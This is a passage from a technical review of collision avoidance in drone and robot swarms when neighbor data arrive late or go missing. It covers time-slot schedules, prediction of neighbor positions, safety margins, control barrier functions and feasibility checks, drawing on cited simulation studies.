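*Dynamic Time Slot Allocation Algorithm for Quadcopter Swarms* (Azem, Tahir and Koeppl, 2022) found a similar limit in an earlier simulation, in which drones swapped places across a circle while each broadcast its absolute position and velocity in a fixed time slot. With 10 ms slots, swarms of more than 18 moving drones always collided. With 20 ms slots, the limit fell to 10 drones. A full round of slots (a frame) lasts 180 ms at the first limit and 200 ms at the second, so frame length predicts the failure much better than the number of drones does. These values agree only approximately with the 175 ms of Mikołajczyk and colleagues, since the drones, the avoidance rule and the collision distance (0.2 m) were different.

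Azem and colleagues then replaced the fixed slots with a dynamic schedule. Each drone calculates which drone most needs to transmit next, giving priority to those that are moving fast relative to nearby drones and heading toward them. With this schedule, 70 drones flew without collisions with 10 ms slots, and 60 did with 20 ms slots. A fixed frame would have lasted 0.7 s for the 70 drones and 1.2 s for the 60. However, only the drones with dynamic slots extrapolated their neighbors' positions from the last reported velocity, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the schedule.

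Extrapolating neighbors' positions does not remove the delay limit for fast drones. In *RVC-NMPC*, Krátký, Pěnička and colleagues (2025) simulated four agile drones crossing a circle. The controller plans ahead, restricts each drone to velocities that avoid the others, and extrapolates every neighbor's motion in a straight line. The drones coped with a delay of 50 ms and with 10 updates a second, but collisions increased markedly when the delay exceeded 100 ms and updates came less than 10 times a second. With a delay of 100 ms and 10 updates a second, the data can be up to 0.2 s old. In that time, a drone accelerating at the permitted 40 m/s² ends up 0.8 m from its extrapolated position.

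Much longer delays can be tolerable when drones have plenty of room. In *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated 150 drones with top speeds of 2 to 3 m/s over distances of hundreds of meters. In two of three scenarios, the share of drones that reached their destinations without a collision fell only from about 96% with a 1 s delay to just above 92% with a 5 s delay. Their barrier lets h fall at only 0.08 per second, compared with 20 per second for the drones at the gate. Two drones approaching head-on at 3 m/s each would therefore begin to slow when they are roughly 150 m apart, and a 5 s delay would bring them 30 m closer.

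About 4% of the drones failed even with no delay, so this result does not establish a safe delay. In the third scenario, drones on an inner and an outer circle flew straight toward each other. All of them succeeded with no delay, but their success rate dropped noticeably at the longer delays. Zhong and colleagues attribute this drop to the shorter time these drones had to react.

### Predicting the neighbor

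Mikołajczyk and colleagues also tested four ways to estimate a neighbor's current position from old measurements. The first draws a straight line through the last two measurements and extends it to the present. The second fits a line to the last four measurements, each corrected for the drone's own movement. The third assumes the neighbor has moved along the planned route, and the fourth uses a small neural network trained on the last four measurements. The table shows the share of drones that collided at a single gate with 5 ms slots.

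| Neighbor data | 25 drones, 125 ms frame | 50 drones, 250 ms frame | 100 drones, 500 ms frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Delayed, no prediction | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Line through two measurements | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Line through four measurements | 0% | 3% | 83% |
| Planned route | 36% | 92% | 100% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% | 9% |

The line through two measurements makes matters worse because it amplifies their errors. If each distance has an error of 10 cm, extending the line by a whole frame gives an error of 22 cm, more than half the margin. A line through four measurements reduces this to 12 cm. The four-measurement line fails with 100 drones, probably because the measurements then span 1.5 s, and few drones in a crowd fly straight for that long. Mikołajczyk and colleagues did not test the correction for a drone's own movement separately, so its share of the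 improvement is unknown.

Predicting neighbors' positions from their planned routes fails for a different reason. The prediction moves each neighbor at up to the speed limit, but the drones actually fly at about half that speed because of congestion and the shields. Drones therefore yield to neighbors that are not where the prediction puts them, and 59–93% never reach the goal.

With 100 drones, the typical error for close neighbors was 49 cm without prediction and 14 cm with the neural network, compared with 10 cm from measurement error alone. The longest frame at which at most 5% of drones collided was 150 ms without prediction, 250 ms with the line through four measurements, and 350 ms with the network. The added safety slowed the swarm, so about 2.7 drones a second reached the goal with the network, compared with 3.7 without delay.

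These gains shrink when measurement errors last a whole frame. With 100 drones, both methods kept collisions at or below 5% only for delays up to 175 ms, and the network had no clear advantage until the delay reached 350 ms. Mikołajczyk and colleagues had trained the network on errors that changed at every step, and on an earlier version of the controller.

Prediction can also cause collisions. With 50 drones and a 125 ms frame, 0.4% collided when the network made predictions and none did without it. Mikołajczyk and colleagues therefore recommend switching prediction on only when the frame exceeds the limit found without prediction. That limit has to come from tests with held errors. With 100 drones and held errors at the same 125 ms, 48% collided without prediction and none did when prediction used the line through four measurements.

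### A wider margin in a bottleneck

According to the delay budget, a wider margin should let a shield tolerate older data. In the simulation it had the opposite effect. Mikołajczyk and colleagues raised the enforced separation for 50 drones with a 250 ms frame and no prediction:

| Enforced separation | Margin | Drones that collided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 0.4 m | 48% |
| 0.9 m | 0.6 m | 72% |
| 1.1 m | 0.8 m | 69% |
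| 1.3 m | 1.0 m | 63% |

The wider margins also cut the flow of drones to the goal by a third to three fifths. With 100 drones, every drone collided at every margin.

Robots crowding toward a 2.31 m gate cannot keep such distances, so the shield's constraints conflict and it has to loosen them. It did so in 1% of control steps at a separation of 0.7 m, 7% at 0.9 m and 12% at 1.3 m, mostly where the crowd was densest and the wider margin was most needed. The swarm of 100 starts with a spacing of 1.05 m, so a separation of 1.1 m is impossible from the outset.

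Conflicts of this kind become more likely as a group grows. Zhong and colleagues note that n drones have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to keep apart but only 3n control inputs (an acceleration and two turning rates for each drone). With seven or more drones, there are at least as many pairs as inputs. They added a constraint that tries to keep all of a drone's neighbors on one side, so that moving away from one does not mean moving toward another. In their scenario with two opposing groups of 75 drones, the constraint reduced the number of steps without a solution from 215 to 164 per drone and raised the share of successful drones from 89% to 96%.

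The separation theorem in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* assumes that every drone finds a position satisfying all its constraints at every step. If a wider margin leaves a drone with no such position, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the margin looks more cautious. Before widening a margin, a designer should therefore check that the robots still fit through the narrowest passage and count how often the shield has to loosen its constraints.

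### Which part of the controller needs the prediction

Both the routing layer and the shield receive old neighbor data. To find out where the old data do harm, Mikołajczyk and colleagues gave the neural network's predictions to the routing layer, the shield, or both. They used a layout with two gates, where the swarm must also split between routes.

| Prediction supplied to | 50 drones, 250 ms frame | 100 drones, 500 ms frame |
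|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35% collided | 100% collided |
| Routing only | 35% | 100% |
| Shield only | 0.4% | 11% |
| Both | 0.4% | 8% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the shield, which acts on individual pairs of drones. With 100 drones, the typical error for a close neighbor was 44 cm, more than the whole margin. The routing layer uses only the crowd density within 5 m. When a crowd moves together, its density stays about the same, so an old snapshot is still useful. With 100 drones, delay raised the typical error of the density estimate from 8% to 40%, but on average the estimate inside crowds was only 3% too low.

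The routing layer still matters for safety, because it spreads the drones out before they reach the gates. When Mikołajczyk and colleagues switched off its response to crowding, collisions among 50 drones without prediction rose from 35% to 53%. In the control without delay, the shields intervened in 40% of steps instead of 22%.

The routing layer tolerates old data partly because its main plan is made before the flight and uses no neighbor data. A team that used neighbor data to plan its routes during the flight would depend on that data much more. Mikołajczyk and colleagues leave open whether such a team would need prediction in both layers.

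## Choosing a safety margin for late or missing data

The delay budget gives the oldest data that a given margin covers. A designer usually has to do the reverse and choose a margin from a log of data ages. Wider margins can lead to more collisions, as they did at the simulated gate, so the margin should be only as wide as the data and the robots' limits require.

### Adding up the margin

The round robots of the crossing example touch when their centers are 0.80 m apart. Suppose each robot's position estimate can be off by 3 cm, so the calculated distance between two robots can be 6 cm too long. Suppose also that a robot can stray 4 cm from its commanded path because its wheels slip and the shield corrects it only at fixed intervals. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that satisfying the barrier inequality only at the correction times does not guarantee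 safety between them, and adds a term to the inequality to account for this. Adding the 6 cm and 4 cm to the contact distance gives 0.90 m, which this section calls D.

The last part is the distance the neighbor may have moved since the data in its message was measured. If the shield has only the neighbor's last position and its top speed v, this distance is at most v·α, where α is the age of the data. If the message also contains the neighbor's velocity, the shield can extrapolate the position in a straight line. If the neighbor's acceleration cannot exceed a, its true position is then within ½aα² of the extrapolated one, plus α times any error in the reported velocity. The table shows the separation to enforce for a = 2 m/s² and an exact reported velocity.

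| Age of data | Position only, top speed 1 m/s | Position only, top speed 2 m/s | Position and velocity, either speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.00 m | 1.10 m | 0.91 m |
| 0.2 s | 1.10 m | 1.30 m | 0.94 m |
| 0.6 s | 1.50 m | 2.10 m | 1.26 m |

Sending the velocity removes the need for most of the margin when the data are fresh. This advantage disappears when the data reach an age of 2v/a, the time a robot needs to go from full speed forward to full speed backward, which is 1 s for the slower robots. For older data, the position-only bound is smaller. An acceleration limit doesn't reduce the margin if the message leaves out the velocity, because the neighbor may already have been at top speed.

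A larger team needs a larger margin for random measurement errors. Mikołajczyk and colleagues set their margin at four times the standard deviation of their distance error, so the error in a single measurement exceeds it with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. But their 100 drones take about 100,000 neighbor measurements a second, so an error exceeds the margin somewhere in the swarm about once a second.

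### A fixed margin or one that grows with age

The simplest design uses one fixed margin, based on the greatest data age expected from the network log. If the age can reach 0.6 s, the slower robots always stay 1.50 m apart. If the margin instead varied with the current age, the separation in the team of 20 with independent losses would average 0.98 m, because the average age is only 75 ms.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance*, compared the two approaches for position errors instead of data age. Their simulated drones search the sea without satellite navigation. Each drone estimates its position from its distances to other drones, so errors build up along the chain of drones from the coast. The adaptive margin is three times the estimated size of the error.

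Yang and colleagues tested fixed and adaptive margins with 14 drones searching a 3 km square. A fixed margin of 1 m was too small in about 3% of samples, and the largest error was three times the margin. A fixed margin of 9 m covered every error but slowed the search from 219.4 to 223.0 s. The adaptive margin also covered every error, and the search took 221.1 s. With worse distance measurements, the largest error rose to 3.60 m, so a fixed margin of 3 m was no longer sufficient. Search times differed little because the drones stayed at least 40 m apart in the main run, but in a crowded warehouse, several meters of extra margin would stop traffic.

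### A barrier that accounts for age

A shield can include the growing margin in its barrier function. Let p̂_j be the neighbor's last reported position, v_j its top speed and α the current age of the report. The barrier is

H = |p_i − p̂_j| − D − v_j·α

While H is non-negative, robot i is at least D away from every position the neighbor could have reached. Between messages, p̂_j stays fixed and α grows by one second per second. If n is the unit vector pointing from p̂_j to robot i, and u_i is the robot's velocity command, then

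dH/dt = n·u_i − v_j

The shield's usual rule, dH/dt ≥ −γH, becomes

n·u_i ≥ v_j − γH

The left side is the speed at which the robot moves away from the reported position. At the boundary, where H = 0, the robot must retreat at the neighbor's top speed. It may stand still only if γH is at least v_j, and approach only if γH is greater than v_j.

If the reports are exact, a new message moves p̂_j but cannot lower H. The neighbor has not exceeded its top speed, so every position that fits the new message also fits the old one. With measurement errors, some positions may fit only the new message, and H can drop. Breeden, Zaccarian and Panagou (2024), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Sporadic Measurements and Dwell Time Constraints*, use a similar barrier for satellites and assume that the new region of possible states lies inside the old one. They note that a filter on the measurements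 can enforce this.

A robot with a fixed margin still needs to retreat, although the formula no longer shows this. Suppose the shield enforces a fixed 1.50 m with γ = 1 per second, and messages arrive every 0.6 s without delay. A robot is standing 1.50 m from its neighbor when a message arrives, and the neighbor then drives straight at it at 1 m/s. The calculated distance does not change until the next message, so the robot stays where it is. When that message arrives, the true distance is 0.90 m. The robot must now retreat, but at only 0.6 m/s at first, and the robots touch before the third message.

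With the age-dependent barrier, the robot starts to retreat at 0.4 m/s right after the first message and gradually speeds up. After 0.6 s the robots are still 1.23 m apart. With the fixed margin, raising γ to 5 would also prevent the collision, but the robot would have to jump to 3 m/s when the second message arrives.

### When the robot cannot retreat

A robot cannot satisfy the inequality at the boundary if it is slower than its neighbor's top speed or if a wall blocks its retreat. Stopping always satisfied the Robotarium's inequality, but it is not enough here because the neighbor may keep approaching.

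A robot between two neighbors faces opposite demands. If it is on the line between their reported positions, moving away from one means moving toward the other. Adding the two inequalities cancels the robot's velocity. For neighbors with the same top speed v and data of the same age, a permitted velocity exists only if the gap G between the reported positions satisfies

G ≥ 2(D + v·α + v/γ)

With D = 0.90 m, v = 1 m/s and γ = 5 per second, a robot between two neighbors needs a gap of 2.2 m when its data are fresh and 3.4 m after 0.6 s without a message. In a 3 m gap, the robot therefore runs out of permitted actions after 0.4 s without a message, even if neither neighbor has moved.

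Breeden and colleagues derive the same kind of limit for satellites, which may wait hours for a position measurement from the ground. Their barrier is valid only if the controller can increase the separation faster than the uncertainty grows, and this condition sets the longest permitted gap between measurements. The limit was 390 s for a simulated rendezvous and 8.18 hours for a satellite holding its place in a high orbit. The second simulation still worked with gaps of 11.4 hours because the error bound was conservative. *Safe Open-Loop Strategies for Handling Intermittent Communications in Multi-Robot Systems* (2017) uses the neighbors' reachable sets to calculate how long a robot that has lost contact may continue its last command.

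### A safety radius calculated separately from the controller

Many teams already have an avoidance controller and do not want to rewrite it for each radio. Quan, Fu and Cai, in *How Far Two UAVs Should Be subject to Communication Uncertainties*, leave the controller unchanged and put all the uncertainty into the radius that a drone keeps clear around itself. Their separation theorem covers controllers that keep a set distance when the data are perfect. Such a controller also keeps that distance from the obstacle's estimated position when the data are imperfect, provided that

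v_m ≥ v_o + v_b + v_bo

where v_m and v_o are the top speeds of the drone and the obstacle, and v_b and v_bo are the fastest rates at which the errors in their estimated positions can change. As with the age-dependent barrier, the drone must be able to outrun whatever approaches it.

The method then finds a radius large enough that the true distance is safe too. To account for momentum, Quan and colleagues replace each position p with p + v/l, where v is the velocity and l is the rate at which the drone adjusts its velocity to the command. This is the point where the drone would come to rest if told to stop. The required radius is

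r_s = √((r_m + r_o)² + r_v²) + r_e − r_o

with r_v = (v_m + v_o)/l and

r_e = v_o·τ + v_o·θT/(1 − θ) + b + b_o

Here r_m and r_o are the physical radii of the drone and the obstacle, τ is the longest delay, T is the interval between messages, θ is the probability that a message is lost, and b and b_o are the largest estimation errors. The square-root term accounts for momentum, and r_e accounts for imperfect data.

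In one simulation, an obstacle with a 10 m radius flew at 5 m/s toward a drone with a 5 m radius and a top speed of 10 m/s. The formula gives a radius of 5.30 m with perfect data and 14.30 m with a 1 s delay, 10% message loss, and estimation errors of 3 m and 1 m. The delay adds 5 m and the estimation errors add 4 m. The loss adds only 6 mm because messages came every 10 ms and the formula uses the average effect of loss.

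For the team of 20, with ten messages a second, 20% loss and a top speed of 1 m/s, the loss term is 2.5 cm, but a neighbor can travel a further 50 cm during a run of five losses. The term is the same for bursty and independent losses, although bursts cause much longer gaps. Any deviation from the average has to fit within b_o. It is safer to set τ to the greatest age that the margin should cover, including runs of losses, and drop the loss term.

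The simulations confirm that the speed condition matters. With a 2 s delay and fast-changing errors, the right side of the condition added up to 16 m/s, more than the drone's 10 m/s, and the estimated distance fell below the intended limit after about 11 s. When all the drones avoided each other, the separation held even though one obstacle was as fast as the drone.

Quan and colleagues also flew three tests with small drones whose true positions came from a motion-capture system. No drones collided under delays of up to 2 s and loss of up to 30%. However, the drones' top speed was 0.1 m/s, so even the longest delay added only 20 cm to the radius. The formula extends to several obstacles, but only for starting positions from which the drone can avoid them all. A drone surrounded by four obstacles may be unable to escape under any controller, and Quan and colleagues leave open how to identify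 the starting positions that allow escape.

### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

Instead of enlarging a radius, a shield can tighten its inequality. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the error in the estimated state never exceeds a known bound ε. For two robots with estimated relative position r̂ and relative velocity w, their constraint takes the form

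2r̂·w − (a + b|w|) ≥ −γĥ

where ĥ is the barrier calculated from the estimate. The term a covers the error in ĥ. The term b|w| covers the error in the direction between the robots, which does more harm at higher speed. For the distance barrier of the crossing example, b is 2ε. With ε = 10 cm, the true value of h could be 0.73 m² instead of 1 m², and the permitted closing speed falls from 0.35 to 0.24 m/s. To cover old data, ε must include the neighbor's possible displacement as well as the measurement error.

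Cosner and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, whose position estimate was off by 0.4 m. The Segway crossed the safety limit after 3 s with an ordinary barrier but stayed within it with the robust version. They also tested the method on a real Segway that used a camera to estimate its position. Designers who cannot bound the error may be able to use the robust barriers in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025), which do not require knowing the error's size.

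A worst-case bound can be needlessly cautious if large errors are rare. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) lets the designer choose σ, the minimum probability that each pair of robots stays safe. It derives linear constraints that meet this minimum from the distribution of the position errors, which must have a finite range. Setting σ to 1 gives the worst-case constraint. In simulation, six robots swapped places without a collision at σ = 0.9, while two collided under an ordinary barrier that treated the noisy positions as exact.

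The probabilities in these methods refer to different events:

| Method | What it bounds | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Cosner and colleagues | No probability: safe whenever the error is at most ε | As long as the bound holds |
| Luo and colleagues | Probability that a pair is safe, at least σ | One pair, one time step |
| Yang and colleagues | Probability that a position error exceeds the margin, at most 1/9, or 1.11% for normally distributed errors | One drone, one time step |

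Even a high probability of safety at each step can become a low one over a whole mission. If the steps are independent, Luo and colleagues' bound for one pair over N steps is σᴺ, which for σ = 0.9 drops to 35% after ten steps. At ten steps a second, keeping a pair safe for an hour with 99.9% probability would require a σ of about 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁸. Luo and colleagues consider such a value too conservative over long runs and set σ for each step instead.

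The independence assumption is also wrong for late data, since one long gap affects every step until the next message. A neighbor's movement is not random noise either, because a robot heading for a doorway keeps heading for it. A more sensible margin therefore treats measurement errors as random but covers the neighbor's full displacement up to a chosen maximum data age. Designers can then use the network log to count how often the data exceed that age.

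### Lost throughput and deadlock

The age-dependent barrier is expensive in ordinary traffic, because it treats every neighbor as if it might turn around and attack. Consider robots driving in single file at 1 m/s. The robot ahead has moved on since its last message, but the shield still guards against its return. To drive at a constant speed v, a follower needs a true spacing of

D + 2v·α + 2v/γ

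where α is the highest age between messages. With γ = 5 per second, this is 1.5 m for an age of 0.1 s and 2.5 m for 0.6 s. The flow through a doorway then falls from 0.67 to 0.40 robots per second.

Wide margins can also stop traffic completely. In the version of Luo and colleagues' method where each robot calculates its own command, a robot brakes to a stop when its constraints conflict, which they warn can leave robots deadlocked short of their goals. Deadlock is still possible with narrow margins. Quan and colleagues describe two drones at the exit of a narrowing passage, each with a wrong estimate of the other's position that makes the exit appear blocked. A larger radius keeps the drones far enough apart to pass one after the other, but it slows traffic.

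### Checking that a permitted action remains

Before adopting a margin, a designer can check whether it leaves the robots any permitted action. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, give an exact test. Write each constraint k as b_k + G_k·u ≥ 0, where u holds the commands, G_k describes their effect on the constraint and b_k is everything else. The feasibility reserve is

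M = max over u of min over k of (b_k + G_k·u)

For any choice of commands, the inner minimum is the slack of the tightest constraint. M is the largest value this slack can take when the commands stay within the robots' limits. The shield's program has a solution exactly when M ≥ 0.

For the robot between two neighbors, b_k is γH_k − v, and the robot's velocity enters the two constraints with opposite signs. Adding the constraints cancels the velocity, so M can be no larger than γ(H₁ + H₂)/2 − v. If this bound is negative, a stronger motor would not help. Only a wider gap, fresher data, a smaller D or, if H₁ + H₂ is positive, a larger γ would help.

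To test a margin, the designer can take robot positions from a simulation or a log, put the candidate margin and the highest expected age into every b_k, and calculate M. A positive M applies only to that moment, and the robots may still move into a position where M is negative. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) simulated this problem in a small system with a large state error. From several starting points, a controller that had satisfied the robust constraint at every step still reached states where no input could satisfy it.

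Their remedy is to add further barriers that keep the system where a safe input exists for every state the data allow. The proofs cover systems with a single, unlimited input, so they do not yet apply to robot teams. Cosner and colleagues instead use a shield that allows an action only if a fallback maneuver, run by a prepared backup controller, could still bring the robot to a known safe set within a fixed time.

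If M is negative, Sah and Keshavan's calculation also identifies which pairs of robots are responsible. In 52 simulated conflicts, relaxing the constraint on the identified pair restored a solution in 94% of cases, compared with 4–6% for simple rules such as relaxing the constraint on the closest pair.

They also use the test to choose responsibility shares, by solving a linear program that maximizes the smallest slack of any robot. In simulations with 6 to 12 robots of differing strength, equal shares left at least one robot without a solution in 51% of control steps. Their shares reduced this to 6.2%, and the number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160. But the linear program needs the current states of all the robots, and the simulations did not include delay. With delayed data, both M and the shares would be calculated from outdated states.

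### What relaxing a constraint does to the guarantee

Many shields avoid programs with no solution by letting the solver loosen constraints at a cost. With slack s ≥ 0, the rule becomes

dH/dt ≥ −γH − s

and H can now become negative. If the slack never exceeds s_max and H starts non-negative, H stays above −s_max/γ. For a barrier measured in meters, with γ = 5 per second and a slack of at most 0.5 m/s, the robots may come up to 10 cm closer than intended. A designer can add those 10 cm to D and keep a real guarantee, but only by capping the slack, and with a cap the program may again have no solution. Without one, as in the shield of Mikołajczyk and colleagues, there is no minimum distance that the solver must respect.

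Safety also depends on which constraints the solver may loosen. Yang and colleagues allow slack only in the constraints that steer a drone toward its target and turn it to face the right way. The collision constraints stay hard, so when the two conflict, the solver compromises the drone's task rather than its separation. Their guarantee covers only the steps in which the optimization problem has a solution and the errors fit within the margin. In the simulated searches with 10 to 21 drones, every problem had a solution, but the drones were moving in an area several kilometers wide.

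When no division of responsibility works, Sah and Keshavan's method applies the commands that minimize the worst constraint violation across the team. In the 24 runs where this happened, 10.7% of steps had no solution, compared with 17.3% when each robot relaxed its own constraints. Coordinating the relaxation therefore helps, but the safety proof does not cover the steps without a solution.

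## Predicting where a neighbor is now

A margin that covers everything a neighbor could have done since its last message soon becomes too wide for busy traffic. The shield can use a smaller margin if it predicts the neighbor's current state from its last reported one and applies its barrier function to that prediction. The margin then has to cover only the prediction error.

Engineers already use prediction to compensate for delay in a robot's own motors. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), a simulated car follows another while its acceleration lags behind the command. With an accurate predictor, the shield kept the same distances as without delay. When a disturbance made the prediction wrong and the shield didn't allow for the error, the car broke the distance limit. The car can predict its own motion because it knows which commands it has issued. Ballotta and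 Talak point out that a robot doesn't know its neighbor's recent commands, which makes communication delay harder to compensate for.

### Four kinds of prediction

| Method | What the neighbor must send | How the error grows with age α |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Position, velocity, time stamp | At most ½aα² for acceleration limit a, plus α times the velocity error |
| Line through several messages | Position, time stamp | As above, plus a lag in turns and amplified measurement noise |
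| Simulation of the neighbor's policy | State, time stamp, goal or route | Slowly if the simulation is right, in proportion to α if it has the speed wrong |
| Learned predictor | Whatever the network was trained on | No formula; the designer has to measure it |

Using the neighbor's last reported acceleration in the prediction doubles the largest possible error to aα², because the neighbor may switch from full acceleration in one direction to full acceleration in the other just after sending the message. Book and Bradley therefore leave it out, although their robots transmit it.

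If the messages contain no velocity, the receiver has to estimate it from past positions. Using more positions reduces noise but slows the response to turns. The next table shows both effects for a neighbor that reports its position ten times a second and accelerates steadily at 2 m/s². The last column gives the standard deviation of the predicted position when each reported position has a random error of 1 cm.

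| Source of the velocity | Error after 0.1 s | Error after 0.6 s | Noise after 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent in the message, exact | 1 cm | 36 cm | 1 cm |
| Last two positions | 2 cm | 42 cm | 9 cm |
| Last four positions | 5 cm | 55 cm | 3 cm |

A velocity in the message avoids this trade-off and costs only a few bytes.

By simulating a neighbor's policy, a robot can anticipate a turn before it begins. Every robot needs a copy of the policy and enough information to run it, including the neighbor's goal. This is difficult because the neighbor's motion also depends on its own neighbors and its own shield. The planned-route predictions of Mikołajczyk and colleagues overestimated neighbors' speeds in crowds. They left out the policy's response to crowding because it depends on the density around the neighbor, which the predicting drone does not observe. If a neighbor has slowed to 0.5 m/s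 but the simulation moves it at 1 m/s, the predicted position is off by 5 cm after 0.1 s. The constant-velocity prediction would be off by at most 1 cm.

A learned predictor can pick up such interactions from recorded motion, but it is usually trained to minimize average error. If neighbors at a junction turn left half the time and right half the time, the prediction with the smallest average error may be straight ahead, even though none of them go that way.

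### A neighbor that turns just after its last message

Two robots drive north side by side at 1 m/s, with their centers 1.20 m apart. They touch if their centers come within 0.80 m. The left robot sends its position and velocity, then immediately turns right at constant speed and at its acceleration limit of 2 m/s², which takes it around a circle with a radius of 0.5 m. The right robot keeps driving north and receives no further messages.

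| Age of the message | Error if the shield uses the old position | Error of the constant-velocity prediction | Limit ½aα² | True distance between centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.20 m | 0.04 m | 0.04 m | 1.16 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.39 m | 0.16 m | 0.16 m | 1.05 m |
| 0.6 s | 0.56 m | 0.35 m | 0.36 m | 0.89 m |

The predicted distance stays at 1.20 m, but the robots touch after about 0.72 s. A line through the left robot's earlier positions would give the same prediction, because that robot had been driving straight. A simulation of its policy would predict the turn if it was part of the planned route, but if the robot's shield was avoiding a third robot, the simulation would also have to include that robot.

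The turn comes close to the limit ½aα² in every row, so the limit is realistic. If the right robot's shield adds this limit to a separation of D = 0.90 m, with γ = 5 per second, the robot has to start moving away 0.38 s after the message. It would have to do so even if the left robot had driven straight on, because it has the same data in both cases.

For such robots, a reported velocity no longer reduces the margin once it is more than 1 s old. At 1 s, the constant-velocity prediction is off by 0.89 m, while the old position is off by 0.84 m.

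### A learned barrier with a learned predictor

Ballotta and Talak train three neural networks: a barrier function, a controller that corrects the nominal action, and a predictor. They start from a theorem about a distributed barrier, which each robot evaluates from its position and velocity relative to its neighbors. If the robots know these relative states exactly and their actions satisfy the barrier condition in every neighborhood, the whole team stays safe. The theorem assumes that robots beyond some distance don't affect safety and that neighbors are interchangeable.

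A graph neural network suits this structure. It treats each robot as a node and each available relative state as a link, processes all links with the same small network, and combines the results. It accepts any number of neighbors, and their order does not affect the output. Learned weights let some neighbors, such as the closest, affect the output more.

Training adjusts the barrier network to give positive values for safe states and negative values for unsafe ones. It also penalizes large corrections and actions that let the barrier value fall too fast. After training, only the controller and the predictor run on the robots. Unlike the quadratic programs in earlier sections, this shield does not check the barrier inequality before it acts.

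For robots that accept velocity commands, the last action reported in each message is the velocity, so the message contains enough information for a constant-velocity prediction. The predictor is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which estimates the neighbor's current state relative to the receiver from recent messages and their ages. Training divides the prediction error by the true relative state, so the same error in centimeters counts more when the robots are close.

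Training all three networks together failed, so Ballotta and Talak alternated, updating the predictor ten times and then the barrier and controller ten times. The predictor could then learn from steady behavior, and the controller could learn to work with predictions of a given quality. For a second type of robot, which steers like a car, they first trained the controller on undelayed information and then trained only the predictor.

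In simulation, ten robots of radius 0.05 crossed a square with sides of 3 to reach assigned goals, with a communication range of 1. Each message arrived after a random number of 0.03 s steps, averaging c times the number of robots in range of the sender. With c = 0.5 and four robots in range, the average delay is 60 ms. The safety rate is the share of runs without a collision, out of 100 runs per setting.

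| Setting | Safety rate |
|---|---|
| Velocity-controlled robots, no delay | 100%, even with twice as many robots |
| Car-like robots, no delay | Above 80%, even with twice as many robots |
| Either type, with delay | Substantially higher with the predictor than without |

Ballotta and Talak show the rates for the runs with delay only as plotted points. Even after 100 runs without a collision, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

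For the velocity-controlled robots, part of the gain may come from a more cautious controller rather than from the predictor, because the controller with a predictor had trained with delay and the one without had trained on perfect data. The evidence from the car-like robots is cleaner, because their controller trained without delay and only the predictor was added.

More robots in the same square mean more neighbors and therefore longer delays. With c = 0.2, the safety rate stayed steady at up to twice the original density. But this controller had trained at c = 0.5, so its delays stayed within the training range even with twice as many neighbors. With c = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the safety rate fell as density increased, which Ballotta and Talak attribute to delays longer than those in training.

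The rule for discarding old messages may have contributed. The velocity-controlled robots ignore data more than five steps old. With c = 0.8 and eight robots in range, the average delay is 6.4 steps. If delays are independent, a receiver has no usable message from a given neighbor about 39% of the time, and the controller leaves that neighbor out of its calculation when this happens.

The controller also rarely outputs a correction of exactly zero, so robots stopped beside their goals, and longer delays left them farther away. Ballotta and Talak tried switching off the correction whenever the learned barrier indicated that the nominal action was safe. Nearly all robots then reached their goals, but the safety rate dropped, especially with long delays, because this check relied on predicted states.

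Nobody has formally verified the learned barrier. Training penalizes violations of the barrier's conditions at sampled states, which does not prove that the conditions hold everywhere. The theorem also assumes exact relative states, which a predictor cannot supply. Ballotta and Talak call prediction a serious bottleneck for robots with more complicated motion.

### Adding prediction to trained policies

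Retraining a policy for every radio is expensive, and a manufacturer may not allow it. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a filter that replaces old neighbor data with estimates of each neighbor's current state.

The filter combines a recurrent network with a Kalman filter, which weighs a prediction against a new measurement according to their expected errors. The network learns how a neighbor's state changes from one step to the next, using recordings made without delay. When a message arrives, the filter corrects its estimate of the neighbor's state at the message's timestamp, then runs the network forward to the present. If no message arrives, it keeps predicting from the last corrected state. The method assumes a fixed control rate and time-stamped messages that arrive in order from each sender.

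In six simulated tasks, policies generally kept more of their reward with the filter than without it as delay increased. The gain was largest for a two-legged walker with several controllers, which collapsed at even short delays without the filter. A simple Kalman filter without the learned network did about as well in one task with simple motion, but failed for the walker and a jointed arm. In two tasks with separately moving agents, the full filter did about as well as a method that builds delay compensation into training.

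Mednikov and Gal report only reward and prediction error, not collisions. A policy can earn a high reward over many episodes and still collide in a few, so these results do not show that the filter makes a robot team safer. Prediction errors were also highest in the two tasks most like collision avoidance, in which agents spread out over landmarks or chase one another. Mednikov and Gal explain that the agents' intentions cannot be predicted from their states alone.

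The training data may also include too few examples of the hard braking and sudden turns that a shield's predictor needs to learn. Mednikov and Gal used recordings from late in the policies' training, when motion had become more stable, and smoothed the actions in the more detailed simulators.

### From a prediction error to a margin

A prediction can support a guarantee only if its error is bounded. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a general method for using such a bound, which is to evaluate the safety function at every state the bound allows and use the lowest value. For collision avoidance, this amounts to enlarging the neighbor by the largest possible error.

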